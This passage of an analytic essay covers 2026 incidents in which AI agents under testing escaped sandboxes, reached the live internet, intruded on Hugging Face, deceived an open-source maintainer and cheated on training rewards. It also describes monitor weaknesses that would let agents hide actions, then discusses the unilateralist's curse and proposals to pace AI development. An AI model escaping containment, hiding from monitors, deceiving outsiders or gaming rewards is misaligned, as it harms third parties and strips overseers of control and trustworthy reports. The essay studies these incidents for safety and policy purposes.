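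Public disclosure is slower. Manifold Security, which sells protection for AI systems, collected 59 reported incidents in which agents caused harm their operators had not intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports that the median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days, and that only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause. The count excludes incidents that nobody disclosed, so the true disclosure record is probably worse.

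### What stopped and what resumed

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it first found signs of trouble. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated OECD summary, also mentions a temporary halt in training. At the end of August, Anthropic itself described a narrower pause, lasting several weeks and covering its riskier training environments. AISI ended its runs within an hour of the alert. It now requires testers to justify internet access each time and is adding monitoring that can block actions during a test.

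OpenAI made the largest changes. It blocked the cyber test on 20 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

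These precautions can delay work and add expense. Under the new rules, staff have to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the monitoring takes computing power equal to about 20% of what is used to run the models it covers. A rival that skipped the monitoring would save the money spent on that computing power.

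In September another research model got limited access to the internet, this time through a configuration error. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models around 20 September. During the pause, news came out that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

The pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days, but OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used its strongest models to attack the barriers around its new offline training environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI admitting that these agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws before resuming training. It said it had found no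 route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review earlier in the year by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had found further weaknesses. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

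### A risk that outsiders had not accepted

Security firms that break into companies to test their defences normally get permission first, in a contract that lists which systems they may attack. None of the organisations in these cases had agreed to anything similar. Hugging Face did not know it was part of an OpenAI experiment, and the maintainer who argued with AISI's agent did not know it was an AI.

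Outsiders can also benefit from these tests. If nobody measures what a model can do, its developer may release something that lets criminals attack the same companies deliberately. This is Wildavsky's argument applied to testing, and it is a good reason to run such tests. But it doesn't justify exposing strangers to them if testers can learn the same things from simulated targets or from companies that volunteer.

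Offline tests may miss some abilities. AISI wanted its agents to have the tools a real attacker would have, and Anthropic thinks the field still has to decide how much realism is worth the risk. But testers can often supply those tools without giving agents access to the rest of the internet. AISI's agents needed a connection mainly to download software. AISI could have put that software in the sandbox or limited downloads to a short list of sites.

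Consent is harder to get when the danger is an escape, because nobody can predict whom an escaped agent will reach. Van de Poel's conditions for experiments on society suggest substitutes, such as approval from a public body and compensation for those harmed. The testers' reports describe neither. AISI is a public body, but the person its agent deceived still had no say in the test.

### Two readings of the same incidents

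An optimist can see these incidents as trial and error under difficult conditions. The organisations survived, the known damage was limited, and testers found and corrected specific faults. Anthropic discovered its incidents because OpenAI had published its own, so the lesson reached a rival in two days. OpenAI also found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same test when it gave them ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, which suggests that much of the danger came from the test conditions.

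A pessimist would answer that the barriers failed before anyone knew the models could get past them. The damage was limited partly because of what the agents were trying to do. Hundreds of them had access to another company's live systems and used it to look for a better test score. With much the same access, agents trying to destroy data could have done far more harm. The repairs also failed to keep up with the agents. OpenAI closed one route in early July, but agents found another within days, and two months of further work did not prevent the escape in September. AISI's agents began acting against outsiders on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's public warning.

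The optimist mostly describes what developers did after each failure, while the pessimist mostly describes what they knew beforehand. Both descriptions fit the events of 2026, but they lead to different expectations about stronger models, and those expectations can be checked.

As with alignment faults, correct forecasts would support the optimist if developers could repeatedly predict which barriers a new model would defeat. If new models kept escaping by routes nobody had considered, the pessimist would look right even if each escape did little harm. It would also matter who noticed an escape first, because a developer whose barriers and monitors work should almost never learn of one from its victim. In July, Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did.

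Counting incidents is of limited use. Anthropic's six bad runs in 141,006 amount to about one in 23,500. To be 95% confident that the rate had fallen to a tenth of that, the company would need about 705,000 similar runs without an incident, and by then it would probably be testing a different model. A falling count could also mean that agents were hiding their escapes better, so testers would have to stage some escapes and measure how many their monitors caught.

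The most informative evidence would be about what causes models to try to break out. OpenAI found that cheating had become more common over the training runs that led to the July attack. In one case, an agent was rewarded in training for copying a hidden program it was supposed to recreate. If OpenAI removed such rewards and the next models stopped trying to break out, even when given impossible tasks and weaker barriers in a safe offline test, that would strongly support learning by iteration. If they kept trying, the developers would have repaired the barriers without changing the behaviour.

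According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent investigators to examine, after serious incidents, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the planned remedies would deal with the cause. METR's own investigators had six days at OpenAI. Their remit left out the earlier training incidents and OpenAI's response. The company could remove non-public information from their report, although they noted where it had removed anything important to their conclusions. One reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* thought these terms far too restrictive and wanted the kind of access that American air accident investigators get. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, which is longer than OpenAI's September pause.

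## How many independent actors can start a dangerous trial

When OpenAI paused its training runs in September 2026, its rivals could continue theirs. Dangerous research is usually like this, because several laboratories have the skill and money to run the same experiment. Once one of them goes ahead, the others' restraint makes little difference, however carefully they weighed the risks.

### Why good judgement is not enough

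When many well-meaning people can each take an action alone, they will take harmful actions too often, because the most optimistic of them decides whether each one happens. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In one example, only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb works until the late 1970s, and all of them kept it secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy kept the public out of important decisions.

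In the model, N actors consider the same act. It has a true value V*, which is the same whoever does it and is negative if the act is harmful. Nobody knows V*, so each actor makes an estimate with a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. If F(x) is the chance that an error is no larger than x, the chance that one actor mistakes a harmful act for a good one is

p = 1 − F(−V*),

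and the chance that at least one of the N actors does so is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose 20 laboratories could each run a harmful trial, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it worthwhile. The chance that all 20 hold back is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 64%. That chance would be 23% with five laboratories and 92% with 50. This can happen even if none of them is selfish or careless. The average of their estimates of the trial's value is probably close to the truth, but whether the trial happens depends on the highest estimate.

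These figures assume that the laboratories make their mistakes independently. In practice they read the same papers and may trust the same flawed safety study. Suppose there is a 3% chance that such a study misleads all 20 at once, and that each laboratory's own mistakes bring its total chance of error up to 5%. The chance that at least one goes ahead is then about 36%. The last column below shows how often a majority would get it wrong if they voted:

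| How the laboratories make mistakes | At least one favours the harmful trial | Most of them favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 64% | About 1 in 2 billion |
| Partly together, as in the example | 36% | 3% |
| Always together | 5% | 5% |

Shared mistakes weaken the curse, but they also weaken the case for voting, since a vote can't correct an error that everybody makes.

### The principle of conformity

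Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people who can each act independently for the common good should become less willing to act alone, until the group as a whole no longer acts too often.

The simplest way to follow it is to share evidence and reasons before anyone acts. This may reveal that the optimist has overlooked something, or that everyone else has. But people often still disagree after a long discussion, and sharing hazardous information may itself cause the harm.

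A scientist who cannot consult the others able to run a trial can still allow for them by asking what the trial is likely to be worth if they have all decided against it. Sensible bidders in an auction make a similar adjustment. The winner has probably overestimated what the item is worth, so they offer less than their own estimate. Bostrom and colleagues work this out for a case in which the true values of trials and the errors in people's estimates both vary around zero with a standard deviation of one unit. If only one person can act, she should go ahead whenever her estimate is above zero, but if four people can, each should go ahead only if her estimate is above 1. For a trial with a true value of −1, the higher threshold cuts the chance that any of the four runs it from 50% to about 9%. A trial with a true value of +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time, because only one of the four has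 to be convinced.

Few people can do such calculations about a real experiment, so they may do better to defer to the group. They can follow an existing law or custom, hold a majority vote, or, if they cannot communicate, imagine how a vote would go. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would help, because in the example with 20 laboratories a single decision-maker is wrong only 5% of the time. Biologists followed this principle in 1974, long before it was named, when they stopped some recombinant DNA experiments until they could discuss them together at Asilomar.

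Deciding who should vote is harder. If only those who can run the trial may vote, the electorate will lean in favour, because some people could have built the equipment but chose not to, thinking the trial a bad idea. This rule also excludes the people the trial might harm, who may number in the millions.

### Dissenters and vetoes

Daniel Ellsberg, whom many people now admire, broke this principle in 1971 when he leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War. Most of the officials with access to the papers presumably thought that leaking them would be wrong, so if Ellsberg had imagined a vote among those officials, he would have kept quiet.

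Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the lone actors who turned out to be right and forget the others. They also suggest Ellsberg might have won a vote that included outsiders. This is a weak reply, because anyone can get the answer they want by choosing the voters afterwards. Their better answer is that the curse is one influence among several. If a society already punishes dissent too much, a tendency to act alone may bring it closer to the right balance. They think scholars were once too deferential, but science now rewards originality and being first, so the curse may do more harm than it used to.

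Dissenters who follow the principle defer to the group only in their actions. They can still believe that the group is wrong and keep saying so. That freedom would not have helped Ellsberg, who could hardly have made his case in public without revealing what was in the papers.

The same arithmetic applies to people who can block a trial. If 20 committees must all approve a beneficial experiment and each has a 5% chance of wrongly opposing it, there is a 64% chance that at least one blocks it. The most pessimistic committee then decides for all of them. Bostrom and colleagues therefore want people to be as reluctant to block something alone as they are to start it alone. That seems right when the two mistakes do about equal harm. If a trial could do permanent harm, there is more reason to accept some wrongful vetoes, since the scientists can usually apply again next year. But people can die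 because of a delay, as they did with streptokinase.

### Horsepox

In January 2018 a Canadian team led by the virologist David Evans published a paper on how it had made horsepox, an apparently extinct virus, from synthetic DNA. Horsepox is not a serious danger to people, but it is closely related to smallpox, which killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century before vaccination eradicated it. Critics feared that the paper would make it easier to bring smallpox back.

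Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether this was a case of the unilateralist's curse. He imagined one scientist in 100 pursuing research that no one should do. By the formula above, if each of 100 scientists has a 1% chance of making that mistake, there is a 63% chance that at least one does.

Noyce and Evans (2018), who did the experiments, defended them in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*. They accepted that any method for making horsepox could also make smallpox, but argued that the world needed to know this. Governments had relied on locking up the known smallpox samples in two places, in Russia and the United States, and they argued that synthetic biology had made this inadequate. Thiel (2018), the academic editor of the horsepox paper, argued in *Synthetic viruses* that the experiments did not greatly change the likelihood of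 smallpox returning.

The company that funded the work wanted a new smallpox vaccine. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, found little scientific support for using horsepox as a vaccine and an even weaker business case. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, also concluded that the benefits did not justify the risks, and called for stronger oversight of experiments that could lead to a pandemic.

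The warning to defenders had some effect. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, experts had thought it infeasible to make viruses of this family, and after the paper the American government and DNA manufacturers began to consider how to screen orders more strictly. This was a benefit, but the team could probably have warned them privately.

The horsepox work is a case of the curse only if it did more harm than good and other capable scientists had held back. Experts disagree about the harm, and scientists rarely announce experiments they decide not to do, so it is hard to know who held back. The curse is easier to see in how the paper was published. *Science* and *Nature Communications* rejected it, though not necessarily because of the danger, before *PLOS ONE* accepted it. Authors can submit a paper to one journal after another, so the most willing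 editor determines whether it is published. After two earlier controversial studies, a group of journals had agreed to screen papers for information that people might misuse, but screening does not remove the problem if each journal makes its own decision.

### Developers in a race

The actors in the model all want the same thing, whereas AI developers also want to stay ahead of one another. Suppose a training run has a true value of −1 for the world, and four developers judge it with the same typical error as before. Each has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it worthwhile, and the chance that at least one goes ahead is 50%. If the fear of falling behind makes the run look one unit better to each of them, these chances rise to 50% and 94%. Rivalry therefore has the opposite effect to the principle of conformity, which would make each developer less likely to go ahead.

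Anthropic used to promise that it would stop developing and deploying models, alone if necessary, when it could not put the required safeguards in place before they reached the next level of capability (GovAI, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this promise. Anthropic now argues that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because otherwise it might fall behind and let others lead. It turned some demanding safeguards, including a high standard of security against theft, into recommendations for the whole industry. GovAI points out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguards already in place.

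Anthropic's reasoning is partly sound. If one of the four developers in the example refuses to go ahead whatever its estimate, there is still an 88% chance that at least one of the others will. If the developer that refuses is also the most careful of the four, the world may even be worse off.

But dropping the promise also gave Anthropic's rivals a reason to doubt its commitments. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees had told him that the old policy bound the company. Developers will agree to slow down together only if they trust one another to keep the agreement when doing so goes against their own interests.

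### Proposals to slow down together

In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a worldwide arrangement for slowing or pausing AI development. Scientific American reports that the company loosely modeled the arrangement on arms-control treaties and said that laboratories would need a credible way to show they had slowed down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that the company really wanted to slow down.

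The next month, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The letter asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a pause, but did not ask for a pause itself. It argued that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signatories disagreed about a good deal. One Google employee thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because a plan would still be better than panic in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, thought the letter useful because it made people's concern about coordination common knowledge. This is the remedy of sharing one's judgement before acting, which matters in a race, where a developer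 may keep going only because it thinks nobody else would agree to stop.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the letter and then went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, he called on the industry to improve its models more slowly (Amodei, 2026). He worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a more capable group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He thought a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones.

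Amodei committed Anthropic to only one of his three steps, giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. The other two, common limits among companies in democratic countries and an agreement with authoritarian governments, require other people's consent. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

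The American and Chinese governments did not back the proposed slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected it because "whoever wins AI wins", while the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold China back. A worldwide agreement would need both countries, so either can block it. Later that month, they took the much smaller step of setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

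American companies may also break the law if they agree to slow down. Antitrust law is largely meant to stop competitors from agreeing to produce less, and the law firm Holland & Knight's analysis, *AI Pacing Agreements*, warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as such an agreement. Existing exemptions would protect the companies only in part, so they would probably need help from the government. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* adds that the scientists at Asilomar were not racing to make money. It compares AI developers with Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

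In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlines a law that would bind every frontier developer. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast companies could use AI to build better AI. He still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. Anthropic therefore still slows down alone, but it chooses for how long, and Amodei says the leading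 American companies are rarely more than a few months apart in the race.

Amodei also hopes that rivals will copy careful practices because these attract good employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this works well only if Anthropic stays near the front, which encourages everyone to go faster as well as more carefully.

Other critics think the proposed law is too weak. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, the law might make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, said the proposal would not stop progress from becoming dramatically faster than it is now. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Their bill would let Congress decide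 on behalf of people without an AI company, who would have no say in an agreement among developers.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI liked much of Amodei's essay but doubted that Anthropic would act on it. He said the only federal bill the company's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft that would have overridden some state laws and restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. He proposed that someone write the strong bill Amodei describes and see whether Anthropic publicly supports it.
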